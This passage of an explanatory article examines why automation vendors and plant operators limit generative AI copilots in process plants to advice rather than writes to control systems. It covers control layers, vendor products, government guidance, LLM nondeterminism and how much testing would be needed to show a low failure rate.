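# Why automation vendors and plant operators keep generative copilots advisory-only

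## How a plant is controlled and what a copilot could change

In industry, a generative copilot is an assistant built on a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to answer requests in ordinary language. Copilots answer questions, diagnose faults, recommend actions and draft control code for staff at refineries, power stations, water works and factories. Most copilots that help run a plant are advisory-only, meaning that they may read plant data and make recommendations, but a person makes every change. Emerson, a supplier of control systems, says in its explainer *What Is AI‑Assisted Operation in Power Plants?* that AI in this role "does not control the process directly".

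A write is any change that a program makes to a running control system. It can be as small as a new target temperature or as large as a new control program, and much of the argument over copilots depends on which kind of write people mean. The operating company is the firm or utility that runs the plant, while the operator is the person in the control room.

### The layers of control

The basic element of plant control is the loop. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes it in its guide to the security of operational technology, the computers that monitor or drive physical equipment. A sensor measures some property of the process and sends the reading to a controller. The controller compares the reading with a setpoint, the target value, and calculates a correction, which an actuator such as a valve or motor carries out. Engineers call the loop closed when software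 takes the reading, calculates the correction and applies it without a person in between. These loops run continuously, with cycle times from milliseconds to minutes.

A fired heater, a furnace that burns gas to heat a liquid flowing through metal tubes, shows how control loops are stacked. According to Kern's *Fired Heaters*, essentially all gas-fired heaters have one loop on top of another. The upper loop compares the liquid's outlet temperature with its setpoint and calculates how much fuel the heater needs. The result becomes the setpoint of the lower loop, which moves the fuel valve. When an operator types in a new outlet temperature, the two loops adjust the valve. If the lower loop controls fuel flow, it settles in seconds, while the upper loop takes minutes.

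Two main kinds of computer run these loops. A programmable logic controller (PLC) typically runs a machine or a small process, such as part of a car assembly line. A distributed control system (DCS) runs a whole site, such as a refinery or a power station, by sending setpoints to many local controllers and collecting data from them. In both cases, the ordinary control layer that keeps the process at its targets is called the basic process control system. Its programs can be very large. *Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants* (Fu and Gabriel, 2026) reports 28,189 function blocks (small units of logic wired to one another) in the controller of a single gas turbine, whose printed logic ran to 6,979 pages.

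Operators watch the process on displays and use them to change setpoints. Engineers can also adjust the control algorithms and their parameters. The plant's data archive, called a historian, stores the readings. The business network, which includes the company's office computers, lies beyond the historian.

The safety instrumented system has its own sensors, logic and valves. Its one job is to bring the process to a safe state when a measurement passes a fixed limit, which is called a trip. The international standard IEC 61511 governs its design. NIST notes that engineers traditionally kept it physically and logically separate from the basic process control system, so that a failure there could not disable it. With full separation, a copilot attached to the control system has no route to the trip settings. Some newer designs let the two systems communicate, which may create one.

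Engineers usually place the equipment on the six levels of the Purdue model, which dates from the early 1990s. The levels below follow Mathezer's *The Purdue Model*, with a refinery heater added as an example.

| Level | What sits there | Example for a heater |
|---|---|---|
| 0, field devices | Sensors and actuators | Outlet thermometer, fuel valve |
| 1, local controllers | PLCs and similar controllers | The controller that runs the temperature and fuel loops |
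| 2, local supervisory | Displays and alarm servers for one process | The operator's screen |
| 3, site-wide supervisory | Site historian, analysis and management servers | Archive of past temperatures |
| 4, business networks | Office computers at the site | A production planner's computer |
| 5, enterprise networks | Company-wide services | Head-office document system |

The main boundary is between levels 3 and 4, where firewalls control the traffic between plant and office. Equipment at lower levels has more direct access to the process and less built-in security, so it depends on the defences above it. Mathezer points out that the model's designers never meant it for cybersecurity, and cloud services have since blurred its layers. It is still useful for describing where a piece of software sits.

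Language models typically operate at the top levels, 4 and 5, on data exported from the plant, according to *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with eight other agencies. Levels 0 to 3 typically use older kinds of machine learning, such as models that predict equipment failure. This division is already less clear in practice. Fu and Gabriel's assistant, for example, runs on a server at the plant because site rules commonly forbid sending live data to the public internet.

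### What a language model adds

A language model has general engineering knowledge but no knowledge of a particular plant, and no two plants have the same configuration. Retrieval supplies the missing information. Software splits manuals, signal lists and old programs into passages and indexes them. When someone asks a question, it finds the passages closest in meaning and passes them to the model with the question. Kersting and Benndorf (2026), in *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion*, did this for a demonstration machine that sorts metal discs. When the engineer in their example asks whether blue discs are available, the copilot answers that the plant has only chrome, red and black ones. Besides supplying the documents, the researchers had to tell the model where the magazines stood and which way the belt ran, because a list of signals does not give the layout of a machine.

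Manuals describe how a plant should behave, but a copilot needs live data to answer questions about the plant's current state. *FacProcessTwin* (2026) describes a system that reads a plant's process documents, draws the steps as a diagram, connects to the plant's data servers and matches each available signal to its step. The diagram then shows current values. With this kind of link, an operator can ask the copilot why a temperature is rising and get an answer based on the last few minutes of readings.

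A copilot connects to a plant through tool calls. A language model only produces text, so to do anything else it writes a request that names a function and its inputs. Ordinary software then runs the function and returns the result. *FacProcessTwin* puts it this way: "The model selects a call; the tool executes it." What a copilot can do to a plant therefore depends on which tools its builders connect and what permissions those tools have. If every tool can only read data, a bad answer from the model can't change the plant by itself.

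After a turbine trips, an engineer has to trace backwards through the control logic to find what could have caused it, which can take hours. Fu and Gabriel's assistant, now in use at two gas power plants, offers eight operations for this work, such as tracing everything upstream of a signal or finding the path between two signals. Fixed software does the tracing, and the language model explains the result. None of the operations changes anything in the controller. The trace gives the conditions that could have tripped the turbine, but an engineer still needs measurements from the event and their own judgment to identify the actual cause.

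### Four degrees of authority

A copilot's authority over a plant comes in four degrees:

1. Advice: the copilot explains, diagnoses or recommends in words, for instance that the heater outlet is running cool and a slightly higher setpoint would help.
2. A draft for a person to enter: the copilot produces the exact number, table or piece of code, and a person puts it into the control system with their own tools and login.
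3. A write after approval: the copilot can change the control system itself, but sends each change only after a person has approved that particular change.
4. An autonomous write: the copilot sends a change that nobody has approved individually. People may have set limits beforehand, and may watch and reverse the change afterwards.

"Advisory-only" covers advice and drafts. "Write authority" covers approved and autonomous writes.

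A person reads and approves each proposal whether the copilot only drafts changes or also writes them to the controller. But a copilot that only drafts has no connection through which it could change the controller, so a software fault, or an intruder who takes over the copilot, can't alter the controller unless a person enters the change. Once that connection exists, the approval step has to provide this protection.

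The four levels of Kersting and Benndorf's copilot do not quite match these. They are text, code on request, compilation and deployment to the PLC. Compilation only checks a draft, so it belongs with drafts. Deployment is a write after approval, since the engineer must explicitly confirm it. The copilot does not make autonomous writes. Those appear in research such as *Large Language Models for Control* (2025), which studies designs in which the model receives a goal, uses past data or a prediction model, and issues commands directly to the actuators, with a short rationale for each.

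### One heater, five writes

The heater in this example is hypothetical. Its outlet temperature setpoint is 365 °C. The operating company permits setpoints from 350 to 375 °C, and an alarm sounds in the control room if the outlet temperature exceeds 375 °C. At 390 °C, the safety instrumented system trips the heater by shutting off the fuel. A copilot connected to the right systems could make five kinds of write to the heater, listed here from least to most consequential.

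| Write | Example | What goes wrong if it is mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| Setpoint move inside the range | 365 to 372 °C | The heater wastes fuel or spoils some product until someone moves the setpoint back. |
| Alarm limit | 375 to 388 °C | The operator hears of overheating only 2 °C before the trip and has almost no time to act. |
| Controller tuning | A stronger reaction to each error | The temperature swings instead of settling, and the swings may grow until the heater trips. |
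| Control logic download | A new program for the burner sequence | The heater does the wrong thing in some situation, perhaps one that first arises months later. |
| Trip value | 390 to 430 °C | The last automatic protection acts too late, and a tube may burst and feed a fire. |

The order is based on the worst plausible mistake for each kind of change, so it has exceptions. For example, a download that only corrects a comment in the program matters less than a bad alarm limit.

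Tuning is the least familiar item, and a simple calculation shows why it ranks above an alarm. The main tuning parameter, the gain, sets how much fuel the controller adds for each degree of error. Kern recommends deriving it from the plant's own records of how much fuel it takes to raise a given flow of liquid by a given number of degrees. In a simplified case, the controller waits for the heater to settle after each correction, and each correction is *k* times the right size. An error of *e* degrees then becomes (1 − *k*)*e*. With *k* = 1, the first correction removes the error. With *k* = 2.5, each error is 1.5 times the last, in the opposite direction. An outlet that starts 4 °C too cool goes to 6 °C too hot, then 9 °C too cool, and so on. It passes the 375 °C alarm on the third correction and the 390 °C trip on the fifth, although nobody has moved the setpoint. Real controllers act continuously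 and real valves have limits, but too much gain does cause swings like these.

A one-character error in a logic download can reverse a safety condition. Fu and Gabriel give `(A+D)*~B*C` as an example of an expression that a function block may contain. It is true when A or D holds, B is false and C is true. Suppose the block gives permission to light a heater's burners, and B means "flow through the tubes is low". Without the tilde, which negates B, the block would permit lighting only when the flow is low. The program would still compile, and a heater that was already lit might run normally until its next start.

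Poorly set limits contributed to an accident in November 2023, when a heater tube burst at Marathon's renewable diesel plant in Martinez, California. An open valve had diverted most of the liquid around the heater, and covers blocked the air supply to two of the four lit burners. The US Chemical Safety Board's *Fired Heater Tube Rupture and Fire at Marathon Martinez Renewables Facility* (2025) found that the tube metal reached about 930 °C, against a design temperature of 604 °C. The alarm for the tubes in the lower part of the heater was set at 593 °C, 11 °C below the design temperature; the investigators thought 471 °C more appropriate. The company had set no limit on tube metal temperature at which staff had to stop troubleshooting and shut the heater down. Staff kept adjusting the heater for about an hour, although they could have shut it down from the control room. A worker standing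 beside it suffered burns to over 80 percent of his body. The safety instrumented system did not trip because its flow meter was upstream of the point where the liquid was diverted.

No copilot was involved in this accident. People had chosen the limits, and a poor limit has no visible effect as long as temperatures stay normal. During an earlier start-up attempt, colleagues had asked a supervisor to check the tube temperatures with an infrared camera, but he scanned the outside of the heater by mistake. His figures were far below those on the screens, and the operator concluded that the screens could be reading too high. A copilot without write authority could affect a plant the same way, by giving wrong information to a person who believes it.

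The example heater has a single trip for simplicity, but real heaters have several. In an answer published by AFPM, the US refiners' trade association, one refiner lists trips for low and high fuel pressure and for loss of flow on all its heaters, and says it generally does not allow anyone to bypass shutdown systems. Other settings are less strictly controlled. Many plants require management of change, a formal review before anyone alters a hazardous process, but Kern notes that this review has historically missed some of the settings that a heater's override controls depend on, and that control engineers or even operators may change them routinely.

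### The reasons on each side

People who want to keep copilots advisory-only give several reasons. Language models can be nondeterministic, meaning the same input can produce different outputs, and they get some control tasks wrong. Safety standards call for competent people to make certain changes and sign for them. If a copilot's change to the control system causes damage, someone has to bear the liability, and insurers may ask for safeguards or exclude the loss.

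People who want copilots to have more authority point to a shortage of experienced staff and to faults that develop faster than a person can respond. They also expect efficiency gains and note that other kinds of AI already control equipment in some plants.

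## What current products allow and what government agencies advise

Emerson, Honeywell, ABB and Siemens supply control systems and sell AI assistants for industrial plants. The assistants from Emerson, Honeywell and ABB give plant staff information and advice. Siemens' assistant also edits the project files that engineers later load into controllers.

| Assistant | What it reads | What it produces | Who acts | Vendor's reason for involving people |
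|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emerson Ovation Virtual Advisor | Control-system manuals, system history, condition of the control computers | Answers, warnings, likely causes, suggested remedies | Operators and maintenance staff | Taking control from operators adds unnecessary risk |
| Honeywell Experion Operations Assistant | Past and live plant data | Early alerts, help with alarms, recommended actions | Operators, once an expert has approved the advice | Approval makes the advice trustworthy |
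| ABB Genix Copilot | Data from the shop floor and business systems | Answers, summaries, recommendations | Engineers, maintenance teams, managers | None on its product page |
| Siemens Eigen Engineering Agent | The engineering project, electrical design files | Control code, tests, operator screens, device settings | Eigen edits the project and an engineer reviews the work | The code may contain errors |

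### Assistants for operators and maintenance staff

Emerson builds the Virtual Advisor into Ovation, its control system for power stations and water works. Tidwell (2025) reports in *GenAI Comes to Infrastructure With Emerson's Ovation Advisor* that the advisor runs on hardware at the site and needs no internet connection. Operators ask questions in ordinary language and get answers with supporting evidence, so they can check them. The advisor also monitors the control system's own computers. If a controller's memory use passes a threshold, for example, the advisor lists possible causes and recommends remedies. Diagnosing these computers is easier than working out why a heater runs hot, because they are standard equipment that Emerson knows well.

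Emerson's *Industrial AI Is Improving Operator Decision‑Making Without Taking Control* (2026) gives the company's reasons for limiting its product to advice. Emerson says the advisor helps staff "without changing the deterministic control philosophy operators rely on". Control is deterministic when the same measurements and settings always produce the same action. Emerson also states that taking control away from operators "introduces unnecessary risk", but it does not describe or quantify the risk. It calls fully autonomous operation a longer-term goal, so it seems to regard the limit as right for today's products rather than as a permanent principle.

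Honeywell's *Experion Operations Assistant*, a brochure from July 2025, describes software that compares live data with the plant's history and shows predicted events on a timeline. When an alarm sounds, the software displays the related measurements, the likely effects upstream and downstream, and a recommended response. As a second human check, a senior operator or other expert must approve each analysis and recommendation before the operators see it. Honeywell does not specify when this approval happens. Approval in advance would let operators see the advice at once but limit it to situations that somebody foresaw, while approval during an event could cover new faults but would delay the advice.

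The Honeywell product may not be a generative copilot. The brochure refers to "AI and machine learning" and never mentions a language model. If the software uses only older techniques, Honeywell's caution would come from a more general reluctance to let operators act on a computer's advice that no expert has checked, rather than from anything specific to language models.

ABB built Genix Copilot on Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, with models such as GPT-4. ABB offers one version for maintenance teams, another that helps customers install and troubleshoot ABB's measuring instruments, and a third that tracks energy use and emissions. All three answer questions and make recommendations. ABB's product page doesn't mention write access to control systems or explain its absence. ABB may have left it out because of who the users are. A manager who checks emissions doesn't need to change a setpoint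 and probably isn't allowed to. Genix Copilot is clearly advisory, but it is only weak evidence that ABB has considered write authority and rejected it.

### Siemens' agent and the engineering project

Siemens advertises its Eigen Engineering Agent as "Industrial AI that acts, not just advises", which sounds like the opposite of Emerson's position. To see what Eigen acts on, it helps to know how a program gets into a Siemens PLC. Engineers write the program in TIA Portal, where they also design operator screens and list the devices in the plant. Their work is stored as a project, a set of files on an engineering computer. Changes to the project don't affect the plant until someone downloads it to the PLC. According to *Downloading to a PLC*, a chapter in a Packt programming handbook, TIA Portal compiles the project and checks that conditions allow a download, and the programmer must then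 confirm before anything happens to the PLC.

Siemens' earlier assistant, Engineering Copilot, left more of this work to the engineer. It generated code that the engineer pasted into TIA Portal, reviewed, compiled and downloaded, according to *Siemens engineering Copilot*, a summary of the manual by the automation blog Antomatix. Automation World's *Siemens Demonstrates Generative AI Copilot to Automate Engineering Tasks* describes a beta version that could already create and modify parts of the project itself.

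Siemens launched its AI agent Eigen in April 2026 and announced two additions in June (Stroh, 2026, *AI agent for industrial automation with two new functions*). One reads a machine's electrical design, adds its devices to the project, configures their connections and creates the named signals that the program will use, which an engineer would otherwise retype from a list. The other turns a plain-language description of a machine into a complete project. Siemens says that Eigen "does the work", in contrast to assistants that only generate suggestions.

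Siemens' Eigen still returns its work to a person for review. According to Siemens' launch announcement, Eigen splits a task into steps, carries them out, compares the result with the project's requirements and repeats the process "until the work is ready for review". Siemens' *10 ways Industrial AI is changing how engineers work* claims that Eigen "stops advising and starts doing", but also describes engineers as "reviewing output, rather than building from scratch".

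Under the definitions used here, these edits are drafts because they do not touch a running control system. Siemens' slogan is compatible with Emerson's caution because Siemens is talking about preparing a plant's software, while Emerson is talking about operating a live plant. Vendors are willing to let a language model write control code, but they are cautious about applying that code, or any other change, to running equipment.

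Eigen's direct edits to the project make the engineer's review harder. An engineer who pastes in one block of code at least handles that block, but Eigen can change the properties of many objects at once, and a later download may carry all of those changes to the PLC. Successful compilation won't reveal a reversed condition, such as the one caused by the missing tilde in the burner logic. According to Antomatix's *Siemens Eigen Engineering Agent*, Siemens tells engineers to check generated code because it can't guarantee that the code is correct.

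Antomatix's own trial of Eigen shows another weak point. The blogger planted a fault in the program for a conveyor motor and asked Eigen to find the cause, telling it "Do not change anything yet". He allowed it to edit the program only after the diagnosis. But Eigen could have edited the project at any time, so the restriction depended on the model following the instruction. A read-only connection would have given firmer protection.

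#### Downloads and safety programs

Siemens' product page, *Eigen Engineering Agent*, lists code and test generation, operator screens, hardware and network configuration, and explanations of existing projects. It does not list downloading programs to a controller or working on safety programs, the code that runs protective functions. Antomatix's longer list of documented functions does not include downloads either. Feature lists can be incomplete, so these omissions do not prove that Eigen lacks either function.

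One listed feature may affect equipment more directly. Eigen can read and write the parameters of certain drives, the electronics that regulate a motor's speed and torque. It is unclear from the product page whether Eigen writes these parameters only to the project, as part of a draft, or can also write them to a connected drive, where a wrong torque limit could damage a machine.

*tiacommander mcp*, a third-party connector between Siemens' TIA Portal and general-purpose AI tools such as Claude Code and Gemini CLI, lists "Compile-checked download to / upload from the PLC" among its tools. The entry does not mention human approval, although the connector or TIA Portal may still require it. If the download function works as described, a language model can already load a program into a Siemens PLC, and whether it does so in a given plant depends on what the operating company installs and permits.

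#### From machine building to process plants

Two of the customers Siemens names for Eigen build equipment for other companies. ANDRITZ Metals supplies metal-processing plants, and CASMT builds production lines for electric vehicles. Such companies have a chance to catch mistakes in a project during testing, before the line produces anything.

On 25 November 2026, Siemens extended Eigen to SIMATIC PCS 7, a distributed control system for industries such as chemicals, pharmaceuticals, and oil and gas. This version explains and checks existing control logic and builds new control modules from engineering data. Many plants in these industries run for long periods without a stop, so engineers sometimes have to load changes into a live process, with less opportunity to test a draft before it takes effect. The copilot has the same formal authority in a running chemical plant as on a half-built production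 line, but a poor review can do more harm in the plant.

### Claims of autonomous operation

Some vendors advertise more independence. XMPro's *Generative AI tools for industry* offers an ordinary advisory copilot and teams of AI agents, which are programs that pursue a goal through a series of actions. XMPro claims its agents manage complex workflows "with minimal human supervision" and lists "agentic execution" among the benefits. It also advertises more than 3,400 control loops and more than 15 days of autonomous operation, but does not name the plant or describe what the agents did there.

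These claims leave open whether the agents change anything in a control system, because XMPro never states outright that they send commands to controllers. A plant workflow can be a sequence of valve movements, but it can also mean opening a repair order, finding a free technician and notifying the shift supervisor. An agent could do those three tasks on its own without writing anything to the control system.

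XMPro promises rules that restrict what the agents may do, a record of their actions, and a way for people to override them. An override is a weaker safeguard than approval because it only helps if someone notices the problem in time, whereas approval prevents any action until a person agrees. If XMPro's agents write to controllers under these conditions, they have the highest of the four degrees of authority, the autonomous write.

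A copilot's role also depends on the operating company, which chooses the vendor functions to switch on. The two gas power plants that use Fu and Gabriel's assistant have chosen one that cannot change the controller. Honeywell says it is working with Chevron to help the oil company's operators make decisions, which also describes an advisory role. This does not show that Chevron has a general policy against write authority, or that it would apply the same rule to every kind of write.

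### The joint guidance of December 2025

On 3 December 2025, CISA, the Australian Signals Directorate and seven other agencies published joint guidance on AI in operational technology. The other agencies are from the United States, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. BP and several security companies contributed. The guidance covers AI in general, including older machine learning, and only some of its advice is specific to language models.

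The agencies describe language models as commonly used at Purdue levels 4 and 5, but they do not forbid their use at lower levels. Emerson's advisor is already an exception because it is part of the control system.

#### Safety decisions

The firmest statement in the guidance is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". The agencies' reasons are that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and that it can hallucinate, or produce plausible but false information. They use "safety" to mean preventing the equipment from physically harming people or property.

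They do not define a safety decision. In the heater example, raising the trip value is clearly a safety decision, while moving the setpoint within its permitted range probably isn't if the alarm and trip stay the same. Some cases fall in between, such as whether to shut down an overheating heater or keep troubleshooting. That decision concerns safety, but an operator may carry it out from the ordinary control screen. The staff at Martinez faced this choice, and no safety setting had to change for it to go wrong.

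This advice also applies to copilots that have no write authority. The agencies are concerned that a hallucination "would provide operators with incorrect information for decision-making". They also warn that people who rely heavily on AI may miss safety information the AI has missed, and may lose the skill to run equipment by hand.

#### Control in general

The agencies are much less strict about ordinary control. They advise operating companies to "limit active control" by AI without a human in the loop, which stops short of a ban. Their reasons are safety and latency, the delay before a system responds. A language model that takes several seconds to answer is too slow to run a loop that cycles in milliseconds, but it could keep up with the heater's outlet temperature, which takes minutes to settle.

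The agencies ask for caution where AI directly influences control, because a problem can grow before operators notice it. They also discuss AI that is "actively updating control logic", which is one of the most consequential kinds of write. They do not tell companies to rule this out, but they recommend using safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors, or changes of state to decide when a person steps in. For the heater, such a scheme might suspend the AI's changes and call the operator whenever the outlet passed 370 °C or two thermometers disagreed. This would permit some autonomous writes, because the operator would not have to approve every small correction.

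Several of the agencies' other recommendations make sense only if AI has some influence over the plant. The agencies say companies should be able to return an AI-run process to conventional automation or manual control, test the AI away from production first, and record its actions under a separate identity so that investigators can tell them from an employee's. For systems that only give advice, the agencies suggest feeding that advice into the plant's existing change procedure.

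The guidance supports a strict rule for safety decisions and a conditional one for everything else. A company that cites this guidance to forbid all writes by a copilot goes further than the agencies do.

#### Getting data out of the plant

The advice on networks may restrict copilots more than the advice on control. The agencies prefer designs in which the plant sends data out and the AI system has no lasting connection back in. Where data must cross to the business network, they recommend one-way transfer. These measures are meant to stop an intruder who takes over the AI system from using it to get into the plant.

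A copilot that receives data only in this way can't write to the control system, even with a person's approval. To let a cloud-based copilot send approved setpoints, an operating company would have to open a path into the control system and give up part of the protection that the agencies recommend. It could avoid this by having an operator enter the setpoints by hand.

Emerson and Honeywell keep their assistants on site, which avoids exposing plant data to an outside cloud. But an assistant on the plant network is inside the boundary that one-way transfer protects, so its own permissions and those of the systems around it have to prevent it from making changes.

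A copilot such as Eigen can create a security risk even without write authority. Antomatix reports that Eigen connects the local engineering software to a cloud service run by Siemens. The agencies tell companies to prioritize protecting engineering data, such as logic diagrams and network plans, because it stays useful for years and is highly valuable to attackers. Someone who stole a plant's project from a cloud service could study how to disrupt the plant, even if the copilot could never reach a controller.

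The agencies state that following their guidance is voluntary and that it imposes no requirements. The guidance also does not override existing legal duties, so a company that follows it when giving a copilot write authority must still meet the safety rules that already apply to its plant.

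## Nondeterministic output as a reason to forbid writes

Emerson limits its copilot to advice partly to keep control deterministic. The argument presumably runs like this:

1. Control must be predictable.
2. A language model can answer the same question differently on different runs.
3. Therefore a language model must not write to a control system.

Language models, as people usually run them, do produce nondeterministic output. CISA and its partner agencies note that engineers usually build in randomness on purpose. But "predictable" can mean several things, and the conclusion that writes should be forbidden follows from only some of those meanings.

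### Where the variation comes from

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a short unit such as a word, part of a word or a number. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, write it as:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

Here *z*ᵢ is the score of token *i*, *p*ᵢ is its probability, and *T* is a setting called temperature, unrelated to heat. The lower *T* is, the more the probability concentrates on the top-scoring token.

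Hydari and Iqbal work through a case with four candidate tokens that score 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. Suppose these are the scores of four setpoints a copilot might choose for the example heater, which now runs at 365 °C and has a permitted range of 350 to 375 °C.

| *T* | 370 °C | 368 °C | 372 °C | 380 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.9% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| 1.0 | 63.7% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 1.9% |
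| 2.0 | 45.3% | 25.5% | 21.4% | 7.9% |

The software then samples a token by drawing a pseudo-random number and choosing according to these shares. At *T* = 1, about one answer in fifty would be 380 °C, which is outside the permitted range. An algorithm generates the random numbers, so engineers can reproduce the draws by fixing its starting value. They can also skip the draw and always take the top-scoring token. This is called greedy decoding, and setting the temperature to zero has roughly the same effect.

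Rounding often makes greedy decoding give different answers to the same prompt, even though it always picks the highest-scoring token. Computers round as they add, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes to 0 because the 0.1 is lost when the first sum is rounded, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes to 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the order of addition depends on the batch's size, so other people's requests can slightly change a model's scores. When two tokens nearly tie, this can change which one is picked, and all the text after that point may change too.

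In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, researchers gave a large Qwen model the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 placed his birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". When the researchers switched to routines that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical. These routines were slower. In a separate test, an improved version took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26. Developers of the software that serves language models have begun to adopt such routines, according to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026).

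Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, found that increasing the batch size from 1 to 32 changed 62 of a small model's 32,640 token choices. All 62 were near ties, and repeating the run without a batch changed nothing. With more precise arithmetic, batching changed no choices, but the model needed about twice the memory and computing. Batching did not affect one model's scores on 512-token inputs, but on 384-token inputs two of the three batch sizes changed them at more than half of the steps. A plant that tested its copilot on inputs of only one length could therefore wrongly conclude that its output was repeatable.

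An operating company can therefore get repeatable output. This is easiest when the model runs on the company's own server, as Fu and Gabriel's assistant does, because the company controls the hardware, the software and the number of simultaneous requests.

### Four meanings of "unpredictable"

A copilot might pick 370 °C for a heater on one run and 372 °C on the next, even with the same input. Both values are permitted, and the difference would rarely affect the heater, but it makes testing and accident investigation harder. An engineer who has checked one answer has not checked the other, and an investigator may be unable to reproduce a bad decision. Repeatable decoding helps with both problems if the copilot also saves a copy of everything it read. It helps less in daily use, because a copilot on live data hardly ever gets exactly the same input twice, and even a perfectly repeatable model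 could give quite different answers at outlet temperatures of 361.2 °C and 361.3 °C.

Much of the variation in a copilot's output never reaches the plant. If an operator approves a setpoint of 370 °C, the copilot sends 370 °C, and the temperature loop treats it as if the operator had typed it in. Similarly, a PLC runs a finished program the same way on every cycle, even if the copilot could have drafted it differently. Taken literally, the objection to varying output applies to autonomous writes, which reach the controller without review, but not to writes that a person has approved.

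Deterministic output can still be wrong. If the heater should stay at 365 °C but the model's top-scoring token is 372, greedy decoding will produce 372 every time. As Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty put it, determinism "does not depend on which token is correct". In their experiment, training a model to prefer its top choice more decisively cut the share of answers that changed with batching from 53.8 to 38.1 percent, but also lowered accuracy on school mathematics problems by 1.3 to 2.9 points. One advantage of a repeatable mistake is that engineers can find it once and guard against it.

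An engineer can recompute an ordinary controller's output from the error and the gain, but nobody can usefully do this for a language model, whose output comes from billions of multiplications. The copilot can write a reason for choosing 372 °C, but that reason is also generated text and may not reflect what produced the number. CISA and its partners list this lack of explainability separately from unreliability because it makes errors hard to diagnose and correct and decisions hard to audit. It is also a problem for advisory-only copilots, because an operator deciding whether to enter 372 °C needs a reason he or she can check.

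In the simplified heater loop, the errors shrink as long as each correction is less than twice the right size. An engineer knows this holds for every starting error before switching the loop on. There is no comparable proven bound on how far a language model's setpoint can be from the right one, or on how often it will be more than 5 °C off.

Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, describe what such a result would look like. They treat the model as a slow supervisor that adjusts the settings of a fast conventional controller, and write each setting as the ideal value plus an error. If the chance of a large error has a known limit and the conventional loop can absorb moderate disturbances, the whole system stays near its target, within a margin that grows with the error. They call this a design template rather than a theorem, and identify the widespread lack of formal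 stability proofs as the field's central open problem.

### Operators vary too

Two operators might also choose 370 °C and 372 °C, and the same operator might choose differently from one day to the next, but nobody treats this variation as a reason to forbid operators from changing setpoints. Britain's Health and Safety Executive reports that risk analysts typically assume an operator will fail to take the correct action on one demand in 10, even in a well-designed system. With exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, one in 100 may be achievable. These figures cover responses to events such as alarms, not routine setpoint changes, but they do show that the industry accepts fallible decision-makers when it has a rough estimate of how often they fail.

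So predictable control can't require that whoever makes the writes be deterministic. Defenders of the advisory-only rule would have a stronger argument if they dropped nondeterminism and pointed out that no one has established a limit on how often the copilot fails. Risk analysts have a conventional failure rate for operators, and engineers design the protection around it. There is usually no such figure for a particular copilot at a particular heater. This is a serious argument, but it supports a different kind of rule, one that could be lifted for a copilot once there was enough evidence about it.

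### How much evidence it would take

Small error rates add up over many writes. Suppose, for illustration, that a copilot gets 0.1 percent of its writes wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one in 1,000 writes is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. At ten writes a day, the copilot would reach 1,000 in a little over three months. Real errors would probably cluster, since a model that gets a situation wrong once is likely to get it wrong again. Clustering makes an error-free stretch more likely, but it also makes an error more likely to be followed by others.

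Most of these errors would be harmless. If one in 100 were dangerous and the copilot made one write an hour, it would cause dangerous failures at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, or about one every 11 years.

Showing by trial that the rate is that low takes a long time. If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in *t* hours is exp(−λ*t*). For 95 percent confidence that λ is below 10⁻⁵ per hour, this chance must fall to 5 percent at λ = 10⁻⁵, which requires *t* = ln 20 / 10⁻⁵, or about 300,000 hours (34 years) without a failure. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) notes that this method is standard. One failure raises the total to about 474,000 hours (54 years). More cautious methods can require even more testing. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) compares four sets of assumptions,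 and under one of them no amount of failure-free running restores an assessor's confidence after a single failure.

Running a hundred similar heaters at once would shorten the wait, accumulating 300,000 hours in about 125 days. But *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) explains that test results support a reliability claim only if the software stays the same version throughout, so testing would have to start again if the vendor replaced the underlying model halfway through. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) describes a faster method, which tests software on large numbers of randomly generated demands in a simulated environment. A copilot that makes one decision an hour and needs ten seconds for each could get through 300,000 simulated decisions in 35 days. The quality of the result would depend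 on the simulator, which would have to produce blocked tubes and faulty thermometers about as often as real plants do.

#### What the figure of 10⁻⁵ means in IEC 61511

Clause 8.2.2 of IEC 61511-1 limits how reliable a risk analyst may assume a basic process control system to be. Under the first edition (IEC, 2003), the analyst may not assume a dangerous failure rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour unless the system itself conforms to the standard. Ed Marszal, president of the safety consultancy Kenexis, quotes nearly the same rule from the current text. The clause does not require anyone to prove that a control system achieves that rate. A company that wants credit for a lower rate has to design and run the loop as a safety-critical controller, because safety integrity level 1 begins at the same figure.

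Marszal considers the number very pessimistic. Most companies round it to one failure in ten years, and at that rate a small plant with 100 loops would have ten dangerous failures a year, which is not what plants experience. He still defends it, partly because it has to cover human error as well as hardware failure.

The heater's risk analysis probably already allows for one dangerous control failure in about ten years, from all causes. Failures caused by a copilot with write authority would count toward that limit. If they pushed the total above it, the safety instrumented system would have to act more often than its designers planned. The operating company could instead assume one dangerous failure a year. Three failure-free years on one heater would then be enough to support the assumption, but the heater's other protection would have to reduce the risk ten times as much.

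### Limits around the model

Supporters of write authority reasonably reply that the model doesn't need a proven bound if simple, deterministic software stands between it and the plant.

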